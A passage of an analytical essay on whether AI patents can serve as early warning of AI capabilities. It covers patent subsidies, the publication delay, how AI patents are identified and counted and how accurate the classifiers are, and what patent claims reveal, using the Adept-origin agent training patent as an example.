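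WIPO counts over 43,000 Chinese generative AI patent families published in 2024 and 2025, more than in the previous ten years combined. Given the usual 18-month delay between filing and publication, applicants must have filed nearly all of them after the subsidies for applications were due to end. If those subsidies had been the main driver of AI patents, filings should have slowed instead. Subsidies may therefore explain why China patents so much in general better than they explain the recent surge. Officials can still reward patents in other ways, such as tax breaks for companies that qualify as high-tech, and old filing habits may have outlasted the payments.

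State-owned companies are prominent among the filers. China Southern Power Grid, an electricity company, has 622 generative AI patent families, more than the chipmaker Nvidia's 497. A power company may have good uses for generative AI, but it is an unlikely source of advances in autonomous hacking.

### What share prices reveal

Fang and colleagues studied how investors respond to Chinese AI patents to test whether most of the patents are worthless. They reasoned that if companies obtained patents only to collect subsidies, a new patent should do little to raise a company's share price.

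They used an event study, which measures how a share price moves around the date of a piece of news. The version Kogan and colleagues developed for patents in 2017 takes a company's return in a short window around the day it receives a patent and subtracts the market's return. The result is the abnormal return, the part of the movement that is not explained by the market as a whole.

For example, suppose a company worth $10 billion receives two patents, and its shares rise by 0.5% while the market rises by 0.3%. The abnormal return is 0.2%, or $20 million, which is $10 million per patent. Researchers also have to allow for random price movements and for investors having partly expected the grant. Both corrections rest on assumptions, so the figure for any single patent is very uncertain, and averages over thousands of patents are more useful.

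Fang and colleagues found that AI patents were worth more on average than other patents in both the United States and China, across all seven AI subfields they studied. Chinese patents were worth less overall. The premium for AI patents was particularly large for machine learning, planning and language processing in the United States, and for language processing, knowledge processing and vision in China. They conclude that this premium is hard to reconcile with the idea that subsidies alone drive patenting, at least among listed companies.

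This premium is reasonable evidence against the claim that the patents are all junk, but many of them could still be padding. The premium compares AI patents with other patents from the same country, so AI patents could still show one if subsidies had lowered the quality of both. Ownership may also explain part of the premium, because large companies own many of the AI patents and the method multiplies a percentage movement by the company's total value. A movement of 0.01% is worth $100 million at a company worth $1 trillion.

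Universities and unlisted companies, which are important filers in China, have no share price. Stanford SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents* (2026), a summary of the study, describes the premium as extending to university patents, but Fang and colleagues used citations to assess public institutions. For each type of owner, they divided its share of the citations made by private Chinese companies by its share of patents, then scaled the results to add up to 1. In AI, the scores were 0.467 for private companies, 0.321 for state-owned companies and 0.212 for universities and other research institutions.

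Fang and colleagues add the last two figures to get 0.533, and conclude that private companies are more likely to build on state-sector inventions than on one another's. This is misleading because it compares two categories with one. A company with no preference would score a third for each category, or 0.667 for the two together. The actual total is lower, so private companies favour one another's patents, but they cite the state sector often enough to suggest that some of its patents have value.

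Investors price the profits they expect from a patent, and those profits can come from blocking a competitor or strengthening the company's position in negotiations. Even a perfect estimate of market value would therefore not measure capability. The chip licences that would have cost a newcomer up to $200 million were valuable to the patent owners but would have taught the newcomer nothing useful.

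### Changes in the law and in the cost of filing

Chip companies began filing more patents when courts strengthened patent rights. Courts also decide which inventions qualify for a patent, and they have changed their position on software several times.

In *Alice* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that an abstract idea does not become patentable just by being carried out on an ordinary computer. Economists at the US patent office later estimated that, in the technologies most exposed to the ruling, an examiner's first response became 31% more likely within 18 months to include a rejection for ineligible subject matter. The office issued more lenient guidance in January 2019, and over the following year the likelihood fell by 25%. Both changes were presumably due to the new rules rather than to any change in how inventive software engineers were. These figures measure rejections, so they don't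 show how many applicants gave up before filing, but some of the effect would have shown up in counts of granted patents.

Two decisions in 2025 dealt directly with patents on machine learning. In April, the federal appeals court for patents ruled on methods of scheduling television broadcasts and live events in *Recentive v. Fox*. It held that applying established machine learning to a new kind of data is not enough for a patent. In September, an appeals panel at the patent office overturned a finding that an application from Google DeepMind was ineligible for a patent, in *Ex parte Desjardins*. The invention was a way to train a model on a new task while preserving its ability at earlier ones, and the panel regarded this as an improvement in how the model itself works. The office made the decision a binding precedent in November and told its examiners in December how to apply it.

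Together, the decisions give applicants a reason to present their inventions as improvements to the model, where they might once have described a clever use of it. An analyst reading patents from this period could see better training mentioned more often and mistake a change in drafting for a change in research. The effect will take time to appear, because a company's first application in response to *Desjardins*, if filed in late 2025, would normally become public in mid-2027, although examiners may approve older applications sooner.

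AI could also raise patent counts by reducing the time and money needed to write applications. The chip company with patentable inventions "sitting around" had not patented them because the process took too much of both. With a language model that turns an engineer's notes into a draft, companies could apply for patents on many more of the inventions they already have. Fees and attorneys' checks would still impose some limit.

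The argument that AI drafting increases patent filings is much stronger than the evidence that it is doing so on a large scale. According to SoftBank Group's transcript, Son told shareholders that he used GPT-4 at an earlier stage, to debate his ideas. In one session it raised objections for more than ten rounds before calling his plan feasible and wonderful. He did not say whether his five patent firms used AI to write the applications. If AI drafting becomes a major cause of rising patent counts, counts should rise in fields like packaging and plumbing as well as in AI, so growth in AI patents alone would need another explanation.

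### The case for taking volume seriously

People who work with patents professionally often treat volume as a sign of real inventive activity. In *An Explosion of GenAI Patent Filings* (2026), the law firm Loeb & Loeb describes "a two-year surge that dwarfs the prior decade" and expects the true numbers to be higher, because recent applications remain confidential. Its commentary uses WIPO figures from *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (Harrison, Supriya and colleagues, 2026), prepared by a team that included two people from the data firm EconSight. WIPO measures inventions by published patent families, and says that China's growth "reflects sustained and intensifying research activity."

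The subjects of patents have changed along with the technology, which is good evidence that companies don't file at random just to reach a number. In 2023, WIPO counted 881 patent families on large language models and 2,370 on generative adversarial networks, an older technique for making images. By 2025, there were over 14,100 on language models and 5,245 on the older technique. But a company that wants to impress investors also has good reason to file on whatever is fashionable, and WIPO links the surge to the excitement that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

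Filing in several countries is a better sign that an owner takes an invention seriously than filing in one, because each office charges its own fees. WIPO counts 3,297 generative AI families published in at least two jurisdictions in 2025, up 71% from 1,931 in 2023, while the total for all families doubled in one year. These international families made up only about 9% of the 2025 total. That share may grow as applicants extend recent filings abroad, so the other 91% are not necessarily padding. But the slower growth of the international families suggests that the headline count exaggerates how quickly owners are producing inventions they consider worth the extra cost. An invention patented in several countries may still be a product built on a model that another company trained.

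## The delay between filing and publication

Outsiders usually have to wait 18 months to read a patent application, and other delays often add to this.

### The publication timetable

US law requires the patent office (USPTO) to keep an application confidential until 18 months after its priority date, the earliest filing date the applicant relies on, and then publish it promptly. Most other countries have a similar rule. Filing the full application later doesn't restart the 18 months, so Meta's headset application became public less than nine months after Meta filed the full version.

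A forecaster should measure the delay from the priority date, because the inventors already had the invention by then. The US filing date can be a year later, so counting from it can make the delay look shorter. Some writers have concluded from these shorter gaps that the delay is exaggerated. IPWatchdog's *The Myth of the 18-Month Delay in Publishing Patent Applications* (2015), for example, found that 55% of the US applications published in June 2015 came out within 12 months of their US filing date.

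Applicants can shorten the wait by asking for early publication or, as OpenAI has done, by getting a patent quickly. OpenAI filed an application on image generation on 30 March 2023 and received the patent on 5 March 2024, according to Justia's *Patents by Inventor Casey Chu*. But OpenAI's paper *Hierarchical text-conditional image generation with CLIP latents* (2022) had described the same two-stage method almost 23 months before the patent came out. OpenAI used nearly all of the year that US law gives inventors to file after they publish their own work.

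Applicants can also lengthen the wait. The USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication* explains that the office will not publish an application before grant if the applicant requests this when filing. The applicant must certify that it has not filed and will not file for the same invention in any country, or under any treaty, that requires publication at 18 months. An applicant who is undecided about foreign patents cannot certify this. An applicant who later files abroad must either withdraw the request first or tell the office within 45 days of the foreign filing.

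If the applicant abandons such an application before grant, it normally stays confidential permanently. A lab that cared only about the US market could therefore apply for a patent, see how the examiner responded, and withdraw without revealing anything. NYU Stern's *New Research Debunks Popular Perception that Entrepreneurs and Inventors Prefer to Keep* reports that only about 7% of applicants chose secrecy in a study of 1.81 million US applications filed after 1995 and granted before 2013. The study predates today's frontier labs, which may have stronger reasons to hide their methods.

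An application that stays secret until grant will usually stay secret for well over 18 months. The average wait for an examiner's first response rose from 14.8 months at the end of 2020 to 20.5 months in January 2025, according to the USPTO's annual report. *More Visibility Into Patent Timing at the USPTO* (2026), a note from the law firm Miller Johnson, puts it at 22 months. Most applications then go through further rounds of argument, and IPKat says a grant can take three to five years.

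### Delays in the data

Counting grants instead of applications involves this longer wait. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index counts grants, and its data ends with the 131,121 AI patents granted in 2024 because later data was not yet available. If those patents took three to five years to obtain, they were filed between about 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Many will have been granted faster, but the newest figures in a 2026 report still mostly describe inventions that are several years old.

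Grant counts also depend on how fast examiners work. The US office had 837,928 unexamined applications in January 2025. The USPTO (2026) announced that it had reduced this to 776,995 by April 2026 and that, for the first time in nearly a decade, it was sending out more first responses in a fiscal year than it received new applications. Clearing a backlog can increase grants even if invention has not increased. It may also affect which applications succeed. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, a November 2026 report by the US Congress's auditors, concludes that the effort to clear the backlog puts the quality of examination at risk.

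Counting published applications gives more current results. Harrison and colleagues used data from March 2026 to cover all of 2025. Even so, an application published in December 2025 on the normal timetable had a priority date around June 2024.

The delay can also distort charts. If an analyst sorts applications by filing year, filings will seem to decline in the last two years, because patent offices have not yet published many of the applications from those years. WIPO sorts patent families by the year they first became public, which avoids the false decline but makes every trend appear about 18 months late.

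### How far AI can advance in 18 months

The cost of this delay depends on how fast AI is improving. One measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. For any steady doubling time, the growth during a delay is:

growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

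If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they will double five times in eighteen months, growing by a factor of 32. A lab might file an application when its best model can complete one-hour tasks. If the lab keeps to this trend, its best model will be able to complete tasks that take 32 hours, most of a working week, by the time outsiders can read the application.

The table repeats the calculation for slower progress and for other delays. Nine months is about how long OpenAI's fastest patents took to be granted, and 36 months is the low end of IPKat's range for an ordinary grant.

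| Doubling time | Growth in 9 months | Growth in 18 months | Growth in 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 5.7-fold | 32-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 7 months | 2.4-fold | 5.9-fold | 35-fold |
| 12 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 24 months | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |

METR's original estimate, in 2025, was a doubling time of about seven months. At that pace, the one-hour model's successor could complete six-hour tasks by the time the application became public. The application would be out of date, but the system it described would still be recognisably similar to the successor. With a doubling time of two years, the delay would hardly matter. Patents are therefore much less useful as an early warning if AI keeps improving at its recent pace than if progress slows.

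The 32-fold figure assumes a smooth trend, and METR's tasks are largely about software, so it applies better to hacking and AI research than to biology. It also shows only how much AI in general improves while an application is confidential. A particular invention may take years to have any effect, in which case its patent could still give some warning:

warning time = time from first filing to capability − time from first filing to publication

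If a new training method produces a dangerous capability a year after the first filing, the 18-month rule means the application is published six months after the capability appears. An analyst would have three and a half years of warning if the capability took five years. Faster progress tends to reduce the warning because it shortens the time from filing to capability, while the 18-month rule stays the same.

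### The transformer patent

The transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, is one example of how these dates work out in practice. Google both patented and published it. The dates below come mainly from the second US patent, *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), and the Government of Canada's *Patent 3144674 Summary* (2023). Patent Leaderboard's *Ashish Teku Vaswani* gives the date of the first US grant.

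| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 May 2017 | Google files its first provisional application |
| 12 June 2017 | The research paper appears |
| 4 August 2017 | Google files a second provisional application |
| 23 May 2018 | Google files an international application |
| 29 November 2018 | The application becomes public |
| 22 October 2019 | The US office grants the first patent |
| 21 July 2020 | The US office grants a second patent |
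| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 10 October 2023 | Canada grants a patent |

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) came out 20 days after the first patent filing. Researchers who want both a patent and a publication often file first, because many countries refuse to patent an invention that its inventors have already made public. The patent application came out 18 months and six days after the first filing, more than 17 months after the paper.

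"Attention Is All You Need" described the transformer and reported its scores on translation tests, and in August 2017 Google explained the design to a wider audience in a blog post (Uszkoreit, 2017). By the time Google's patent application came out, OpenAI had built its first GPT model on the design and Google had built BERT, another influential language model. An analyst who waited for the application would have learned of the transformer after competitors had started using it.

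The application was still public four years before ChatGPT, so a forecaster who recognised its importance would have had plenty of time despite the 18-month delay. But its importance would have been hard to recognise from the text, which lists translation, speech recognition, answering questions, medical diagnosis and image processing as possible uses. The four years also reflect how long it took to turn the design into a widely used product. A lab that can now train and release a new model within months of an invention would leave an analyst much less time.

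Documents from the same family kept appearing long afterwards. In March 2023, the European Patent Office published *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks*, a further application with the same two priority dates from 2017. An analyst who sorted patents by publication date without grouping them into families could have mistaken it for new work.

### The wave after ChatGPT

The same delay appears in the worldwide totals. In its 2024 report, WIPO predicted that the surge of interest after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would show up in patents once the usual 18 months of confidentiality had ended. The number of new generative AI patent families doubled in 2025, which WIPO attributes to research and commercial interest that followed the release.

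Harrison and colleagues count about 14,000 patent families in 2023 and just under 19,000 in 2024. That increase of roughly a third was slower than the average of 43% a year since 2014. Someone who relied on these counts would have seen growth slow down in the second year after ChatGPT's release, while companies were rushing to build on language models, and would not have seen the doubling until 2025.

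WIPO infers the cause mainly from the timing, and other things changed over the same period, including SoftBank's filing drive. Even without that drive, the total would have grown by about 85% in 2025. The timing also fits the 18-month rule well, since most of the families published in 2025 would have had priority dates between mid-2023 and mid-2024. Whatever the mix of new inventions and extra filing, the wave followed the capability that set it off, so it could not have helped anyone forecast ChatGPT.

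Newer kinds of AI may be following the same pattern. In late 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason through problems at length. If another company started work on a similar system in response and filed immediately, its application would normally have become public in the spring of 2026, too late for WIPO's count. WIPO says that reasoning models and agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, are only beginning to appear in patents, although customers were already using both by 2025.

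### When the delay matters less

Eighteen months is short compared with the time some technologies take to reach large-scale production. A new way of making chips may need years of testing and an expensive factory before it affects how much computing power AI developers can buy. If large-scale production begins five years after the first filing, an analyst can read the application three and a half years before then. Hardware performance that doubles every two years also increases only 1.7-fold during the delay.

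Weapons programmes can also be slow enough for a patent application to be published before they finish. More than three years passed between Flyorov's letter to Stalin in April 1942 and the first atomic bomb test. If American physicists had filed an application on the day of the letter and the patent office had published it 18 months later, Soviet readers would have had about 21 months of warning before the test. But a secrecy order would have kept the application hidden, so for long military projects secrecy orders are a bigger obstacle than the ordinary publication delay.

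Deployment can also lag invention by years, either because a product needs safety testing, as new drugs do, or because customers replace equipment slowly, as electricity companies do with their control systems. This delay could matter for some AI risks that depend partly on physical equipment. A model might help someone design a dangerous pathogen, but that person would still need laboratory equipment to make it. Patents on new DNA synthesis machines could become public before the machines are common in laboratories, even if a patent on the model would come out too late to be a warning.

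## How AI patents are identified and counted

Once an application is public, an analyst still has to decide whether it is about AI. Fang and colleagues point out that neither the US nor the Chinese patent office has an official category for AI patents. Anyone counting them therefore has to choose a method, and two reasonable methods can give totals that differ almost ninefold.

### Four ways to find an AI patent

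The simplest method is to search patents for keywords such as "neural network" or "machine learning". Anyone can read the list of terms, dispute it and rerun the search, but AI vocabulary changes quickly. For example, Gong, Zou and colleagues (2025) say in *A Global Dataset Mapping the AI Innovation* that a 2024 study using about 50 fixed terms may have missed recent advances in language processing.

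Small choices in a search also affect the counts. The appendix to WIPO's 2024 *Patent Landscape Report* lists the agency's search terms in full. The search for large language models covers a patent's description as well as its title, abstract and claims, while the searches for other model types leave the description out. A patent can therefore be counted for mentioning a language model in passing in its description, but not for mentioning an older technique there. If WIPO kept these searches for its later update, this difference may explain part of language models' lead over older techniques in its counts. The terms also misspell "probabilistic" in several places, though broader terms in the same searches should catch most of the intended patents.

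Patent offices also sort applications into a hierarchy of technical subjects, such as the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), and analysts can count the patents that carry AI-related codes. These codes don't depend on an application's language or wording, but offices usually create them only after a technology is established. In 2024, WIPO found no proper class for generative AI. Most of the nearest subgroups dated only from 2023, and offices were still moving older documents into them, so a count by code could rise even without new filings. The codes' names can also be misleading. According to IFI CLAIMS's *IFI Insights* (2026), the main code in most leading AI companies' patents is "computing arrangements based on biological models". It covers neural networks in general, so it would be little help to an analyst looking for AI that designs proteins.

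Another method is to look for citations to AI research, since patents often cite scientific papers. This can find patents whose inventors avoided the usual AI terms. It misses patents from applicants who cite few papers, and it can include patents in which an AI algorithm plays only a minor part.

Finally, an analyst can train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to tell AI patents from others. The US patent office built one of the best-known classifiers. Its staff collected "seed" patents that several classification systems all placed in an AI field, and "anti-seed" patents that had no citation or family links to the seeds and generally had different classification codes. The classifier learned from both sets and scored millions of documents for eight AI fields, including machine learning, computer vision, speech, and planning and control.

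Recent methods tend to combine these approaches. The OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025) combines codes with keywords in a form that analysts can easily update as new terms appear. Gong and colleagues started with nearly 100 million patent records and sorted them roughly by keywords and codes. Using GPT-4 on every record would have cost too much, so they had it label only some patents as AI or not, based on their titles and abstracts, and used the labels to help train two classifiers. This method identified 2,356,204 AI patents from 1960 to 2020. Any mistakes GPT-4 shared with the simpler filters could have passed into the final classifier.

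### How little the methods agree

*Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022) applied four methods of identifying AI patents to the same US patents, granted between 1990 and 2019. Together, the methods identified 735,565 AI patents.

| Method | AI patents found | Share of the combined total | Growth in the latest years |
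|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 67,187 | 9% | Accelerating |
| WIPO's codes and keywords | 158,652 | 22% | Accelerating |
| Citations to AI research | 178,004 | 24% | Slowing |
| US patent office's classifier | 595,047 | 81% | Slowing |

All four methods agreed on only 1.36% of the patents, or about 10,000. The keyword search found so few patents that this figure could not have exceeded 9%, but only about 15% of the patents it found were also identified by all three other methods. Any two methods overlapped by about 20% or less.

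The last column of the table is more worrying for a forecaster because, in 2019, an analyst could have concluded that AI invention was either speeding up or levelling off, depending on the method. Hötte and colleagues therefore recommend using several methods.

The researchers tested which set of patents looked most like a general-purpose technology such as electricity, which improves quickly and finds uses across the economy. They did not try to decide which method was right. The keyword set did best on growth and breadth of use, but they caution that this may reflect how closely the keywords match deep learning, which dominated AI at the time. A keyword list that works well for today's main technique could miss the one that replaces it.

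### How accurate the classifiers are

Precision is the share of flagged patents that really are about AI, and recall is the share of real AI patents that the classifier flags. Fang and colleagues report that the US patent office's original classifier had a precision of 40.5% and a recall of 37.5%. They trained their own by giving the office's labelled examples to a language model that specialises in patents, and it scored 97.0% and 91.3%. (One sentence in their introduction reverses the precision figure and describes close to 60% of the flagged patents as true AI patents. By their own definition, close to 60% are false alarms.)

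An analyst who knows both rates can correct a raw count. The number of correct flags equals the flagged patents times precision. It also equals the true AI patents times recall. Therefore:

true AI patents = flagged patents × precision ÷ recall

If the office's original classifier flags 1,000 patents, its 40.5% precision means that 405 are about AI and 595 are not. Those 405 are only 37.5% of all AI patents, so there must be about 1,080, and the classifier has missed about 675. The false alarms nearly cancel out the misses, so the total looks about right even though most of the flagged patents are not about AI. The same calculation for Fang and colleagues' classifier gives about 1,060 AI patents for every 1,000 flagged, with only 30 false alarms, so you could not tell from the totals alone which classifier is better.

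These errors may cancel out well enough for a chart of yearly totals, but that doesn't help someone studying a particular company or technique. If the original classifier flagged ten of a lab's patents as AI, about six would probably be about something else, and it would probably have missed seven other patents that were about AI. The errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly across companies. Reviewers at the patent office found it hard to say when ordinary data handling by programmable logic amounts to AI, especially in planning and control. The count could therefore include many patents from a maker of industrial controllers that aren't about AI, and leave out some from a software lab that are.

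The correction also assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rates in use as it did in the test. This is doubtful for Fang and colleagues' classifier, which they tested on seed and anti-seed patents held back from training. The patent office had chosen both sets to be clear cases. The office's original classifier was tested on harder cases, 368 documents from outside both sets that patent examiners labelled by hand. Part of the gap between 40.5% and 97.0% therefore comes from the difference between the tests. The 40.5% figure is also imprecise because it rests on few documents. The scores that Fang and colleagues quote for the original classifier match a sample of 368 exactly if 40 of the documents were about AI and the classifier flagged 37, 15 of them correctly. That gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 57%.

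Fang and colleagues have other evidence that their classifier is better than the patent office's. Patents that only their classifier flags have stronger citation links to the patents both classifiers flag than patents that only the office's classifier flags. This is a sensible check, but it doesn't show how often their classifier is wrong about an ordinary patent. For Chinese patents, they relied on indirect checks like this one.

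People also struggle to classify borderline patents. *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update* (Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues, 2025) reports that examiners who specialised in AI scored 34.8% precision and 81.6% recall on a random sample from outside the training data. They caught most of the AI patents but also labelled many others as AI. If experts can't label borderline patents consistently, a classifier that learns from their labels will struggle too.

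The patent office has since replaced its classifier with one that uses a newer language model and was trained partly on borderline cases. Pairolero and colleagues checked a sample of patents that the old and new classifiers labeled differently. On this sample, the new classifier had 68% precision and 79% recall, compared with 50% and 21% for the old one. They treat the improvement as an upper bound because most of the borderline training cases came from 2018 and the patents they checked came from 2019.

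The new classifier also changed the count. Among US documents published from 1976 to 2020, the old version flagged about 1.5 million as AI and the new one about 2.3 million, with fewer than 1.2 million flagged by both. Switching classifiers alone would thus have raised the office's count of AI documents by about half. The office also publishes each document's score, so users can get a different total by setting a stricter or looser cut-off.

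### Why published totals differ

Recent worldwide totals seem to contradict each other. IFI CLAIMS counted 107,279 AI patents granted in 2025 and called this the first year above 100,000, according to IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time*. But Stanford HAI had already counted 131,121 for 2024.

| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 183,302 | AI patents granted in China, 2023 | Fang and colleagues |
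| 131,121 | AI patents granted worldwide, 2024 | Stanford HAI |
| 107,279 | AI patents granted worldwide, 2025 | IPWatchdog, from IFI CLAIMS data |
| 209,518 | AI patent applications worldwide, 2025 | IFI CLAIMS |
| Over 435,000 | AI patent families published worldwide, 2025 | Harrison and colleagues |

Some of the differences arise because the sources count different things. WIPO's total, in the last row, includes patent families for which no office has granted a patent, so it should be much larger than a count of grants.

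WIPO's figure is more than double IFI CLAIMS's count of applications, even though WIPO's team took its data from IFI CLAIMS's database and grouped applications into families, which should make the total smaller. IFI CLAIMS may define AI more narrowly. It says it used an extensive list of keywords and codes for generative and agentic AI, but readers have to ask the company for details. It may also have sorted applications by filing date, in which case many from 2025 were still confidential when it did the count.

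IFI CLAIMS finds fewer AI patents overall than Harrison and colleagues do, but more generative AI patents. It assigns 23% of its applications, or about 48,000, to generative AI, while Harrison and colleagues assign 8.7% of their families, or about 38,000.

Definitions affect counts of granted patents just as much. Stanford HAI's figures imply that about 121,000 AI patents were granted worldwide in 2023, while Fang and colleagues count about 50% more in China alone for the same year. The two figures could both be right, because Fang and colleagues include any patent that their classifier places in at least one of seven broad fields, while Stanford HAI uses a different database and a narrower definition.

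A patent total is best compared only with earlier totals from the same source, and only if the source has not changed its method. Growth rates also need checking against the original report. IPWatchdog reports that worldwide patent applications on agentic AI rose 59% in a year, but the original IFI CLAIMS report gives 59% over two years.

### Searching for a dangerous capability

A forecaster would learn little about dangerous capabilities even from a perfect count of AI patents. The US patent office's eight AI fields are techniques and broad tasks, such as speech and computer vision, and none corresponds to autonomous hacking, help with biological weapons or automated AI research.

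WIPO's categories for generative AI come somewhat closer, because they describe what a system produces and where people use it. For 2014 to 2023, WIPO counted 2,226 patent families in security, 134 in military uses, 1,494 that generate molecules, genes or proteins, and 1,340 that generate software or code. But only 189 of the security families involve software or code, while 567 involve images or video, so most of the category probably has little to do with hacking. Only nine military families involve molecules, genes or proteins, and the table doesn't show what those nine inventions do. (The same table puts 620 families that generate molecules, genes or proteins under banking and finance, and none under physical sciences and engineering. WIPO probably swapped the two rows.)

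An analyst interested in automated vulnerability discovery (using AI to find exploitable flaws in software) would have to build a search from scratch. WIPO's procedure for generative AI is a reasonable model. Its team began with broad searches to collect nearly every relevant patent, then trained a classifier to remove the irrelevant ones. They used AI patents that were close to generative AI but not part of it as negative examples. A sample check gave 80% precision and 90% recall.

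For the broad search, the analyst could combine the CPC codes for assessing vulnerabilities (G06F 21/577 and H04L 63/1433) with terms like "penetration testing", "exploit generation" and "fuzzing" (feeding a program unusual inputs to make it fail). The search should also cover software testing, because a company that sells a bug-finding tool may never mention attacks. The negative examples should be near misses, such as spam filters and malware detectors. For example, one of the agentic patents that IFI CLAIMS highlights is a Microsoft patent that uses AI agents to decide whether data is malicious. It would match many of the same terms, but it describes a defensive tool that doesn't need to be able to find new flaws.

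Even an excellent classifier can produce mostly false alarms when the subject is rare. Fang and colleagues' test results imply that their classifier catches 91% of AI patents and wrongly flags only about 0.7% of the others. One patent in five in the test was about AI, so 97% of the flags were correct. Suppose an equally good classifier searched 100,000 patents, of which 100 were about automated vulnerability discovery. It would find 91 of them but also flag about 710 others, so only about 11% of its flags would be correct.

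A language model could then read all 800 or so documents and answer a precise question about each, such as whether the system it describes finds previously unknown flaws without human guidance. Gong and colleagues used GPT-4 in a similar way, and reading a few hundred documents costs little. This would make a narrow search much more practical than it was when analysts had only keywords and codes.

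For protein design, the analyst could combine codes for computer analysis of molecular structures (G16B 15) and for peptides (C07K) with terms such as "protein design" and "sequence generation". The terms would have to be chosen carefully. For example, one part of WIPO's main search matches words like "molecule" close to "generate" but leaves out "protein", so other parts have to catch those patents. It would be harder to judge what a method could be used for. A method for designing antibodies might also help someone design a toxin, but the applicant has good reason to write only about antibodies. The search would return patents from much of the protein engineering industry, and no code separates the methods that could do harm from the rest.

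A search for patents on automated AI research would be even harder to narrow down, because almost any patent on training models is somewhat related to it. IFI CLAIMS mentions a Microsoft patent application for a simulator that helps fine-tune machine learning models. The simulator could be a modest convenience for engineers or a step towards models that improve themselves. In either case, the application would have the same classification codes and most of the same keywords.

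All of these searches would miss general-purpose advances. Developers now use transformers for both hacking and protein design, but a 2018 search for either use would probably have missed Google's patent application for the transformer, which listed other uses. The searches would also miss anything that a lab kept secret or had filed in the past 18 months.

An analyst can check a search's precision by reading the patents it returns, but recall is much harder to check. The usual method is to read a random sample of the patents the search rejected and count how many are relevant. If one rejected patent in 10,000 is relevant, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. With a million rejected patents, the search could miss a hundred relevant ones without the analyst finding any in the sample.

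## What patent claims reveal about capability

After finding a relevant patent, an analyst has to work out what it shows about its owner's abilities. A promising example is *Generation of agentic trajectories for training artificial intelligence agents* (Zarkesh, Lukyantseva and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic owns. It covers agents that operate a computer as a person would, an ability that could help with office work, AI research or hacking.

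### Reading one claim

Claim 1 covers a system for producing training data. The table restates each part in plain words and lists alongside it some things a forecaster would want to know but can't learn from it.

| Part of claim 1 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| A layer of software sits between a user and a screen that shows text and images | Which programs it works with |
| The layer intercepts the user's actions | How many people it has recorded, and for how long |
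| It first saves the state of the screen, including text of any length and images of any resolution | How much data it has collected |
| A transformer translates the actions into commands that a machine can use to repeat them | How large the transformer is, and how often it translates correctly |
| The system builds a data set, with the saved screen as the input and the commands as the correct output | How well an agent performs after training on the data |
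| Software on the user's own computer does the translating and builds the data set | What all this costs |

When an office worker clicks "Submit" on an expense report, for example, the software saves the page as it looked before the click, turns the click into a command to press that button, and stores the two together. An agent trained on many such pairs should learn which command suits which page. Claim 5 adds written thoughts from the user, so the inventors apparently wanted agents to learn people's reasons as well as their clicks.

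A technical reader can learn a fair amount about the method from this claim, but nothing about how good the agents are. The claimed method ends with a data set, so a company could infringe the claim even if every agent it trained on the data was useless. The wording would be the same whether those agents completed 5% of their tasks or 95%, so the claim has a likelihood ratio close to 1 on that question. Several of the patent's drawings show "reliability scores" on benchmarks, so it is worth looking beyond the claims, but those scores can't be newer than the application, which dates from a year before the grant.

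It is also easy to mistake the patent for a description of Anthropic's work, when it appears to describe that of Adept, a start-up that trained models to operate software. The patent relies on eight provisional applications from March and April 2024, with titles such as "Adept Recorder" and "Adept Workflow Language". Its background section includes a founder's announcement of the company, which says "That is why we are starting Adept." *How Anthropic Trained Computer Use* (2026), an online commentary, treats the patent as an account of how Anthropic trained Computer Use, its tool for letting the Claude model operate a computer, because Anthropic announced the tool in October 2024, the same month as the application.

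The commentary never mentions Adept. It also describes a stage in which a stronger model invents extra training examples, and counts this among the steps that the patent protects, although none of the 20 claims includes it. Anthropic may well have trained Computer Use in a similar way, but the patent is evidence of what Adept was doing. (This may be the one patent family that PatentVest thought Anthropic had originally filed itself, in which case even that one began at another company.)

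### What the law requires

Patent law permits all of these gaps. In the United States, the description must enable a skilled person to make and use the invention. The inventor need not have built it, and courts have held that a patent needs no working examples, as the law professor Arti Rai explains in *The Reliability Response to Patent Law's AI Challenges*.

The invention must also have a specific, substantial and credible use. In practice, according to Rai, "credible" rules out little more than perpetual motion machines and other things that contradict known science. Rai told Duke Law School (2025) that to count as useful, it can be enough that the proposal "doesn't defy the laws of physics." The examiner has to show that an invention lacks a use, and rejections on this ground are rare, according to the patent office's manual. The invention still has to be new and not obvious.

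Courts are stricter about very broad claims. Amgen, a drug company, claimed all antibodies that bind to certain sites on a protein involved in cholesterol and block its effect. It had worked out the structures of 26, but millions more might have fitted the claim. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the Supreme Court held the claims invalid because Amgen's instructions for finding the others amounted to little more than "research assignments". The ruling limits how far an owner can claim beyond what it has worked out, but it doesn't force anyone to test a narrow claim. Rai points out that a claim to a particular chemical structure can still succeed if a chemist could make the chemical and the applicant suggests a use for it.

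Some applicants volunteer performance figures. Rai cites a study by Aboy and colleagues of 421 patents on medical AI software, which found that about 30% disclosed how well the system performed. About two-thirds gave some information on the system's design and training, but very few included mathematical details or code. Medical buyers and regulators care a great deal about accuracy, so the share of patents that disclose performance may be lower for other kinds of AI.

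OpenAI's patents show how little a patent owner can disclose. IPKat calls their scope remarkably broad and notes that they describe the models' architecture and training only in general terms. One claim, on generating and editing text, ends with a step that improves the model by "aligning" it through repeated training on labelled or demonstration data. Any company that tunes a chatbot could use the same words. One IPKat reader thought the claim's references to "user instructions" were too vague for a European patent.

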